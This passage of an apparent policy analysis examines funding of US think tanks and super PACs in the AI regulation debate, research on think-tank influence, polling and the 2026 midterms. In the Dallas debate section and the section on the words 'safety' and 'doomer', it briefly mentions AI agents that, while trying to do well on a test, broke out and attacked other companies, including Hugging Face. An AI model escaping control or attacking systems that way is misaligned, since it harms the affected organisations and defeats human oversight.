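| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Heritage Action, FAI Action | Much the same, and even the tax authorities do not routinely get the names |
| Private foundation | Hewlett, Packard | Every grant, with its amount and recipient |
| Super PAC | Leading the Future | Donors' names and amounts, though a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that hides its own |

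Researchers can recover some of the missing donors' names from the foundations that gave the money. They cannot do this for gifts through DonorsTrust, a fund that many conservatives use, because it reports which groups it supports but not whose money it passes on.

About 40 percent of the 75 largest American foreign policy think tanks disclose no donors, according to Cleveland-Stout in *Защо оръжейни компании и чужди държави даряват $32 млн*, a Bulgarian version of an article. His tracker covers money from governments and Pentagon contractors, so it would miss most gifts from venture capitalists.

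The public tax returns of Heritage, AEI, Cato, R Street, ITIF, Mercatus and the Abundance Institute are not enough to establish whether AI companies give them money, how much, or since when. The institutes do not have to publish donor lists on their websites, and a list without amounts would not show which donor an institute depends on most. Anyone who claims that one of the seven opposes AI rules because AI companies pay it, or that it takes no money from them, needs other evidence.

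When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Cato had been opposing regulation for 45 years, and Mercatus had published Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* eight years earlier. Money from today's AI companies cannot have caused those positions, though it could help explain why an institute now writes more about AI than about farm subsidies. The industrialist Charles Koch, who also dislikes regulation, co-founded Cato and has long supported Mercatus. Older technology companies were also giving to Washington institutes well before 2022.

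### FAI's donors

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) discloses more about its donors than the law requires. It lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the venture capital firm a16z among its corporate supporters. Its philanthropic supporters include old conservative foundations such as Bradley and Sarah Scaife, as well as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives heavily to work on existential risk. FAI refuses gifts from foreign governments and from anyone with substantial ties to China or five other countries that the US government treats as adversaries.

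FAI has donors on opposite sides of the dispute over AI safety. The founders of a16z fund campaigns against state AI laws, while Anthropic funds campaigns for AI regulation. FAI's list of supporters gives no amounts or dates and does not separate corporate donors from event sponsors, so Anthropic may have funded research or only sponsored an event. Some individual donors remain anonymous.

Grant records from several foundations show some of the Foundation for American Innovation's funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". It later recommended another $423,500 for the same purpose, calling this an "exit grant" that followed its June 2023 support. Funders generally use that term for a final grant that gives the recipient time to find other money. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* dates the exit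 grant to July 2024. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* and Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* record grants unrelated to AI safety.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $552,500 | Policy research and advocacy on AI safety |
| Hewlett Foundation | June 2024 | $165,000 | A podcast, "The Realignment" |
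| Open Philanthropy | July 2024 | $423,500 | Exit grant for AI safety work |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $1,700,000 over two years | A project on American self-government |

The two AI safety grants total $976,000, a little over half of what Packard gave for work on government. That is enough to pay several researchers for a few years, but FAI clearly had other sources of money.

Samuel Hammond published his call for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in May 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's first grant to FAI. This suggests that Open Philanthropy paid for a view Hammond already held, although FAI may already have been discussing the grant when he published. Daniel King praised the FRONTIER Act about two years after the exit grant, when FAI had less reason to please Open Philanthropy but might still have hoped for more money. FAI lists Open Philanthropy under its new name, which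 could mean that it gave again later or only that FAI updated its web page.

FAI's staff can contradict donors. King, for example, wants the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers to check more AI companies than the bill requires. But an institute with donors on both sides will annoy some of them whatever its staff write. The open-voice policy could also fit an arrangement in which safety donors pay for the scholars who worry about AI and a16z pays for the ones who don't. There is no evidence that FAI works this way, but ruling it out would require a list of which donor pays for which project. FAI's position on a subject where the AI companies agree, such as whether they may train models on copyrighted books without paying, would be a harder test of its independence.

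### Industry money and Leading the Future

Most of the documented industry money went to campaign groups. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025 and has received more than $140 million. The four grants to FAI in the table total about 2 percent of that. *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several of the company's main investors had together given the network over $100 million. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

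Like many free-market scholars, the super PAC Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws, but it pursues this goal by helping candidates win elections. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that its advertisements discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI. A scholar who writes a paper against state AI laws has to argue about AI, so readers can check the argument. However, the super PAC must name its donors, which Cato does not have to do.

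In September the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put total giving by AI companies, executives and investors to such groups at over $180 million. It describes this money as meant to buy political influence. The total is a poor measure of spending against regulation because it includes money from Anthropic, which gives to groups that favor regulation.

The report also names OpenAI as a donor. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in February that the company does not give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) groups because it wants to control its own political spending. The Campaign Legal Center may have counted gifts by OpenAI's executives, or the company may have changed its policy by September. Lehane's statement did not cover charities, so it does not conflict with OpenAI's presence on FAI's list.

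Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future, answered the general charge by saying that the group supports policymakers who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" and protection for consumers. He doesn't deny that the donors have interests, and a denial would be implausible because donors to a super PAC openly pay to elect people who agree with them. The accusation against think tanks is more serious, because scholars present their conclusions as research results, but none of these payments comes with evidence that a scholar changed position.

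Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the Digital First Project, which looks like a small policy institute, does not exist as a legal entity. Its director, Nathan Leamer, said that it belongs to American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up by an executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Leamer has written op-eds and commented on the AI Action Plan, and congressional committees have quoted him.

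In 2022 American Resolve raised $505,000 from undisclosed donors and recorded no spending on staff. Three-quarters of its expenses that year, and 86 percent in 2023, went to Targeted Victory, where Leamer was then a vice president. Leamer now also runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. Quoting him as the head of an independent non-profit would therefore have badly misled readers about what American Resolve was, though the filings do not show what its donors wanted.

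### Effective altruist donors and the Horizon fellows

The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics call the attacks a distraction from the public's own growing worries about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, accuses Anthropic's allies of backing organizations that warn about AI. David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic itself of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

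Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes payments by Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million in two grants, RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI at over $330 million.

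Open Philanthropy had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, says in an interview that it "builds pipelines into public service" (Schneider, *Doing Big Things in Policy*). In 2023 the three senators leading on AI with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow. One of those fellows worked on biosecurity and, according to the senator's office, had little to do with AI policy. While a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for AI developers, he had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

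Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had no active part in selecting or placing them. A 2022 document weakens Zwetsloot's claim about selection. According to the document, the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

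Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thinks fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. The rule is sensible but would affect many programmes, because funders usually support fellowships on subjects they care about. TechCongress, which predates Horizon, has placed 140 technology specialists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them, Lars Erik Schonander, came from FAI and spent a year helping a Senate committee with proposals on small business research grants. Congress uses outside fellows largely because it employs too few specialists of its own.

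The critics also saw a financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, so licences that kept out new competitors might have made Moskovitz richer. He said that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. That June, Anthropic's Jack Clark had said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the critics' theory. Congress has still not passed a licensing law.

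Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers were warning about superintelligence long before Open Philanthropy existed, so its money did not create the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, publicly criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 before he came to share much of its concern. The donors accepted the argument first, then paid for many more people to work on it full time. As a result, policymakers probably heard about catastrophic risk earlier and more often than they otherwise would have. Critics can reasonably object that other problems had no donor of that size.

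Not all the recipients sound alarmed. RAND said that no funder can influence its conclusions, and the study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues somewhat supports this, since sceptics now quote it against predictions of extinction. A CSET spokesperson similarly claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research, but that is harder to test while one donor provides nearly all of CSET's money, because its researchers have no other major donor to fall back on.

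Some safety groups also hide their donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that the group passed at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors to its super PACs. One named donor, Michael Cohen, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer's publisher has taken money from Open Philanthropy, which makes this criticism of its donor's side more credible. Dario Amodei's gift was easier to trace, and Baeza Garcia (2026) reported it in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

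### Nvidia

A company can also influence researchers by frightening them. A former OpenAI employee has collected accounts from people who study chip policy and fear that Nvidia will try to get them fired or arrange hostile press coverage if they argue for export controls. He says he found no conclusive evidence. The accounts are mostly anonymous, and outsiders cannot check them.

When Anthropic defended export controls, Nvidia publicly accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported. But this was an open argument between two large companies and is not evidence of threats to researchers. AEI's chip scholars and Michael Sobolik at Hudson continue to argue for strict controls, so fear has not silenced everyone, though it might have silenced others without the public knowing. For now, the reports of threats give journalists good reason to investigate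 but are too weak to explain any institute's position.

### Staff who move in and out of government

Dean Ball has worked for many of the organizations in this debate. The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025) lists senior positions at Hoover and the Manhattan Institute, then fellowships at Mercatus and Fathom, a White House post as senior AI adviser, and a fellowship at FAI. He has since joined OpenAI, one of FAI's donors. His proposal for private verifiers predates the White House job, and his forecast of automated AI research predates the OpenAI one, so neither employer can have paid him to adopt those views.

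Kara Frederick ran Heritage's technology centre from May 2021 to January 2025 and then became a senior policy adviser in the White House. She had previously worked at Facebook and at the Center for a New American Security, which took Open Philanthropy money for AI research. Judging people by their employers' donors could therefore place her in the effective altruist network, which would be absurd.

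Others moved from government to Heritage. Dustin Carmack, who had begun his career at Heritage and had been chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, was hired at the same time as Frederick (Heritage Foundation, 2021). Heritage later announced that Theodore Wold, a former assistant attorney general under Trump, would work on law and technology as a visiting fellow (Heritage Foundation, *Former DOJ Official Theodore Wold Joins Heritage as Visiting Fellow*, 2025). People from the press offices of Heritage and the America First Policy Institute also joined the new administration in January 2025, but not in AI posts (White House, 2025).

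Such moves are normal in Washington and are one reason donors support think tanks. They also create dependence that donor lists don't show. Scholars who hope to join an administration or an AI company have a reason to avoid criticizing the administration or the company's products. Outsiders can't tell how often scholars hold back for this reason, because withheld criticism leaves no published record.

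Government service produces some financial disclosure. Frederick's ethics form, available from ProPublica as *Kara Frederick*, lists her Heritage pay of $210,000 and her household's shares in companies including Microsoft and Palantir. Nothing in the form suggests that the shares affected her work. But the public could see them only because she left Heritage for the White House. A think tank scholar who testifies to Congress about the same companies does not have to publish anything comparable.

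## Influence on officials and the public

Reaching officials is one of four things people mean when they say that a think tank has influence. A scholar who testifies to Congress has reached lawmakers, but they may ignore the testimony.

Access means contact with officials, and agenda-setting means getting them to take up a subject they would otherwise have left alone. An institute changes a policy's wording if the bill or order would have read differently without it. It changes belief if it persuades officials or voters of something they did not think before.

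| Kind of influence | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Witness lists, officials' calendars, citations in committee documents | An institute's count of its own media mentions |
| Agenda-setting | Officials take up the subject after the institute raises it, and no other event explains the timing | A paper and a hearing on the same subject in the same year |
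| Wording | Drafts from before and after the institute's proposal, or unusual language with no other likely source | A common phrase such as "patchwork" |
| Belief | The same people's answers before and after, or an experiment that assigns messages at random | A poll in which most people agree with the institute |

Access is the easiest of the four to prove. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane met Representative Jay Obernolte the day before the Pro-Human Assembly in September. According to Obernolte, Lehane asked how he could help. The meeting shows that OpenAI has access, but it cannot explain why Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, because he had done so more than seven weeks earlier.

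Influence on the wording of bills is much harder to establish. The House moratorium of 2025 came a month after Adam Thierer's submission to the committee but differed from it in important ways. The licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a more likely example of influence, because they resemble Dean Ball's proposal and few people would think of such an unusual scheme independently. But Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed licensed private regulators for AI before Ball did, in 2019. Only the bill's drafters could say which version they used.

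Influence on the 2025 AI Action Plan is even harder to trace. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before publishing it, so almost any sentence in the plan will resemble one of them. A study matching the comments with the plan would have to focus on recommendations that only a few people made and that Republicans had not already adopted. It would also have to account for Ball, who worked at Mercatus before becoming the plan's lead author and could have included a think tank's ideas without reading any of the comments.

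### Evidence about officials

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) is the largest recent study of think tanks and government. It analyzes citations among about 2 million policy documents that 231 American think tanks and more than 100 government bodies published between January 1998 and September 2021.

Government bodies cited think tanks most often when the cited document referred to scientific research, and mostly cited other government bodies when it did not. In Congress, think tanks accounted for close to 58 percent of citations to documents that referred to research. This is good evidence that congressional staff use think tanks' work, though a committee can cite a paper to support a decision it has already made.

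Party control affects which think tanks congressional committees cite. Kim and colleagues estimate that when Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a House committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. Senate committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democrats. The paper describes the opposite pattern for right-leaning think tanks in both chambers, but its Senate figures show no clear difference. If the House pattern holds, conservative institutes can expect fewer House citations from January.

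The think tanks also prefer to cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning ones cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. The sample contains 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones, which exaggerates the difference. A crude adjustment gives ratios of about seven to one for the left and three to one for the right, so the left still looks more insular. Over the period, left-leaning think tanks became more insular, while right-leaning ones came to cite the other side slightly more.

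Kim and colleagues found that documents on both sides were less insular when they cited scientific research, mainly because they also drew more on institutes that belong to neither side, such as RAND. Citing more research might therefore help a Heritage scholar reach Democrats, but Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether science reduces division or whether people cite more science on less divisive subjects.

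None of this is evidence about AI in particular. The data end 14 months before ChatGPT appeared, and AI is not one of the study's 18 subject categories. The political labels are also rough. One method looks for keywords in mission statements, and the list classes the Rocky Mountain Institute, a clean-energy group, as right-leaning and Open Philanthropy as a non-ideological think tank. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that citations do not capture private briefings, lobbying and staff moves. This gap is serious here because Ball probably influenced federal AI policy more by joining the White House than he could have through any citation.

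Leach's study examines six Senate hearings on AI, held by a Judiciary subcommittee, at which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. The official witness lists include nobody from Heritage, AEI, Cato, R Street, Mercatus or ITIF. The witness closest to being a think tank scholar was Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the subcommittee was mainly interested in her time on OpenAI's board.

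Free-market scholars still had access to Congress. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024 and chose most of the witnesses, but Thierer and AEI's Rinehart both put their case to other committees. A fair count of think tank witnesses would have to include every committee that discussed AI, under both parties.

Leach is more interested in how witnesses shape senators' assumptions than in who attends. She builds on work by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 described privacy as a matter of users' control over their data. Senators who accept that description will probably write laws about consent forms rather than laws that limit what companies collect. The AI equivalent might be describing regulation as a handicap in a race with China. But a study of transcripts can only show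 that witnesses and senators used the same ideas, not that the senators got them from the witnesses, and many senators worried about China before any AI executive testified.

In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators. They randomly assigned legislators to receive a story about AI, expert information or a more general message, then tracked who opened the material or signed up for an online event. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than the general message.

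This work predates ChatGPT, when a state legislator might have received very few emails about AI. Clicking on a link also takes far less commitment than voting for a bill. Still, the result suggests an advantage for social conservatives, who can tell legislators about Adam Raine and other children. The free-market case is mostly about people who can't be identified, such as patients who would have lived if a new drug had arrived sooner.

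### What the public thinks

Recent polls show that most Americans are wary of AI and want rules for it. Gold cites Gallup and Pew Research Center results in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its authors' August survey of 1,000 adults. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* report NBC exit poll figures.

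| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Should government keep rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80 percent yes |
| Pew, November 2025 | Are you more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life? | Nearly the same share of Republicans and Democrats more concerned |
| The Conversation's authors, August 2026 | Do you support or oppose data centres in your community? | 65 percent opposed: 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents, 52 percent of Republicans |
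| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds more harm |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76 percent opposed |

The August survey probably included only about 300 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so its 52 percent figure is not clear evidence that most Republicans oppose data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides better evidence. Its exit poll of thousands of voters found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

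People can want AI rules because they fear for their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, so these answers do not show that the public believes in superintelligence. Gallup's question is especially hard to interpret because it combines AI safety with data security. Someone who cares only about stolen medical records would give the same "yes" as someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

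When the August survey asked opponents of data centres to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, which does not necessarily include concern about superintelligence.

Asking about superintelligence directly helps only somewhat in measuring whether people believe it is coming. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, published a poll in which about 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never be built. A person can hold that view without expecting anyone to succeed in building it, just as a person can support a ban on human cloning without expecting anyone to clone a human. To measure belief, a pollster would have to ask whether and when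 people expect superintelligence, and how likely they think it is to escape human control, before asking what the government should do.

### Whether the China argument works on Republicans

A single poll also cannot show whether think tanks changed anybody's mind, but an experiment could. Researchers could randomly divide a large number of Republicans into four equal groups. One group would read the argument that regulation would let China win, another would read about ordinary AI safety failures, a third would read about superintelligence, and the fourth would read nothing. Everyone would then answer the same question about regulation.

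The sample would need to be large. Suppose half of Republicans support a rule beforehand and one message changes that share by 5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of four groups, or nearly 6,300 Republicans. An ordinary national poll includes only a few hundred. Small experiments are likely to miss modest effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

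In December 2025 the Leading the Future network paid for an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House in Texas. According to Gold, it praised "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China but did not mention AI directly. Its makers presumably thought that beating China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than AI would, though they may have been relying on private polling or just guessing.

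People on the other side of the debate also encounter the China argument. In Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Randan Steinhauser, a Republican organizer, says she often hears from Republicans that if America doesn't build advanced AI, China will. Her husband Brendan claims that "MAGA voters support safeguards". Both could easily be right, because a voter can fear China and also want American companies to test their models. A poll that makes people choose between beating China and regulating AI would not show which voters want both.

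### The Dallas debate

Most Republican officials have not settled their views on AI, so arguments among conservative activists, donors and commentators may matter more than the views of voters who rarely think about it. One such argument took place in Dallas on 9 September 2026 between Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, and Joe Allen, who has long attacked transhumanism on Steve Bannon's programme. A group called Forum organized the event so that the new American right could debate the issues dividing it. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) places the venue about fifteen minutes from the convention centre where President Trump was about to speak.

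Allen described a data centre as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants". "They've already broken out and invaded other companies," he said, evidently referring to the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison presented loss of control, an unfamiliar problem, as one on which a hard-right audience already had firm opinions. It is easy to remember and repeat, and it lets listeners oppose the AI companies without accepting any of effective altruists' claims about extinction. It is a weak argument, however, because immigrants are people with their own reasons for moving, while the agents were trying to do well on a test.

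Lonsdale made the opposite case in a separate conversation with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. According to *Top conservative podcasters spar over the coming AI future*, an article on the partisan blog PolitiBrawl, he argued that America could not slow down because China would not wait. He also wanted to advance open-source AI quickly, so that a future Democratic administration could not restrict everyone to government-approved models. Beck replied that technology companies and Washington had worked together to censor conservatives only a few years earlier, and compared AI to a nuclear weapon that several governments were racing to build.

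Lonsdale and Beck both fear an alliance between government and the largest companies. Lonsdale wants to spread AI before the alliance can form, but Beck distrusts the companies that would spread it. They disagree about whether Silicon Valley is on the conservatives' side, and more evidence about AI's capabilities would not settle that. Lonsdale is not a neutral judge of the question, since he invests in technology companies and has given money to Leading the Future.

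According to Smith's headline, Allen's side won the debate. That is weak evidence of a wider shift, because people who attend a populist debate on a weekday evening are not typical Republicans, let alone typical members of Congress. An event like this can still affect elite opinion without changing many minds in the room. Speakers learn which lines get applause, and congressional staff and donors learn that a person can attack the AI industry and remain in good standing on the right, which may make them more willing to say what they already thought. To detect this effect, a researcher would need to track the same people's public statements over several months.

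The Pro-Human Assembly six days later gave politicians similar information. The New Republic reports that the audience applauded Representative Greg Casar several times when he called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Representative Lori Trahan presented the FRONTIER Act as the first of "a long sequence of small correct decisions". Applause does not reliably show which bill could pass, because a ban is easier to cheer than a reporting requirement.

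### "Safety" and "doomer"

Conservatives also argue about the word "safety". It used to be the ordinary term for work on preventing harm from AI, but many Republicans came to associate it with censorship and the Biden administration. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The renamed centre continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, and Trump's order on pre-release testing a year later used the term "security".

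The administration was therefore quicker to drop the word "safety" than the work itself. Brendan Steinhauser's group calls itself the Alliance for Secure AI, and "security" is an easier word for a Republican to use because it suggests foreign enemies and hackers. The drawback is that an official who thinks only about security will look for an attacker, and the Hugging Face case had none until OpenAI's own agents began attacking.

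The term "safety" remains popular with Republicans when it refers to children. Bret Swanson of Heritage dismisses "safety-ists" yet accepts that AI presents real challenges for children. Counting how often conservative papers mention safety will therefore mix child safety with broader AI safety, and the same author may hold opposite views on the two.

The label "doomer" covers too many people. Critics apply it to Evan Hubinger, who gives a high estimate of extinction risk, and sometimes to legislators who only want companies to report accidents. Using one label for both lets critics answer the modest proposal by ridiculing the frightening forecast. Supporters of regulation do much the same when they call every opponent a tool of Big Tech. Some people call themselves doomers, including Liron Shapira, who interviewed the Steinhausers for his programme *Doom Debates* and asked each of them for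 a "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Critics on the left also object to the industry's vocabulary. Leach complains that "hallucination" makes a chatbot's false statements sound like flukes, and that "lab" makes a company sound like a scientific institution. She may be right that such words affect how senators think, but people often choose words that suit what they already believe. Pollsters could cheaply test whether wording changes opinions by describing the same law to some Republicans as an AI safety law and to others as an AI security law.

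### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). NPR counted seven Senate gains the next morning. Late results from Mississippi and Alaska raised the number to nine and gave Democrats a majority of 56 to 44. Boston 25 News' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that they had also gained 42 House seats by mid-November.

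Republicans lost the 2026 midterms mainly for reasons other than AI. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which reports the Associated Press's voter survey, attributes the result mostly to inflation, corruption and dislike of Trump. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to choose their most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Roughly nine in ten called corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. In NBC's poll, 23 percent called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Those shares are high for an issue that barely existed in 2024, but voters could name as many factors as they liked.

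The August survey report argues that data centres cost Republicans votes. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Those raw figures are weak evidence, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centres. Opponents were still more likely to favour the Democrat after adjustment for party, ideology and demographic differences. But many Democratic candidates attacked data centres, so some of their supporters may have adopted that view after choosing the candidate.

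Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. NDTV Profit reports their totals, which are based partly on the groups' own figures.

| Network | What it wants | Midterm spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules in place of state laws | At least $54 million | At least 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

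Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The losers included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks also mostly stayed out of close contests in the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, as summarized in the blog post *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

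The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic House primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, but NDTV Profit reports that the victory cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who withdrew because the company's employees objected so strongly.

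Winning candidates also do not always adopt their backers' views. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new data centre permits during the campaign and still lost. Both men evidently thought voters wanted more restrictions, though the two cases do not show whether changing position helps a candidate.

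The midterms are a less decisive test of free-market ideas than either side claims, because few voters had the chance to choose between preemption and state laws, or between licensing AI models and leaving them unlicensed. The Conversation reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. A free-market scholar would probably oppose that ban, but might agree with one of the Democrats' most effective complaints. In Ohio's Senate race, campaigners attacked the Republican, Jon Husted, for voting to give data centre developers large tax breaks, which Cato's scholars would also have reason to oppose. In October, some House progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies, which a libertarian could also support.

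Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI will do more harm than good, which is the clearest evidence that the free-market groups have not persuaded the public. Thierer, Pethokoukis and Swanson have all argued that AI's benefits will be enormous, but most of the electorate either has not heard the argument or does not believe it. The result does not show how many more voters would have been hostile without the groups' work. Leading the Future often chose not to make the argument, even though it had tens of millions of dollars to spend on it.

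Free-market groups can still get much of what they want without persuading the public. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. So Republicans can block the Sanders-Casar ban even without Trump's veto if they stay fairly united. But the same rule makes it very hard for supporters of preemption to pass their own law, and until they do, California and New York can keep regulating AI.
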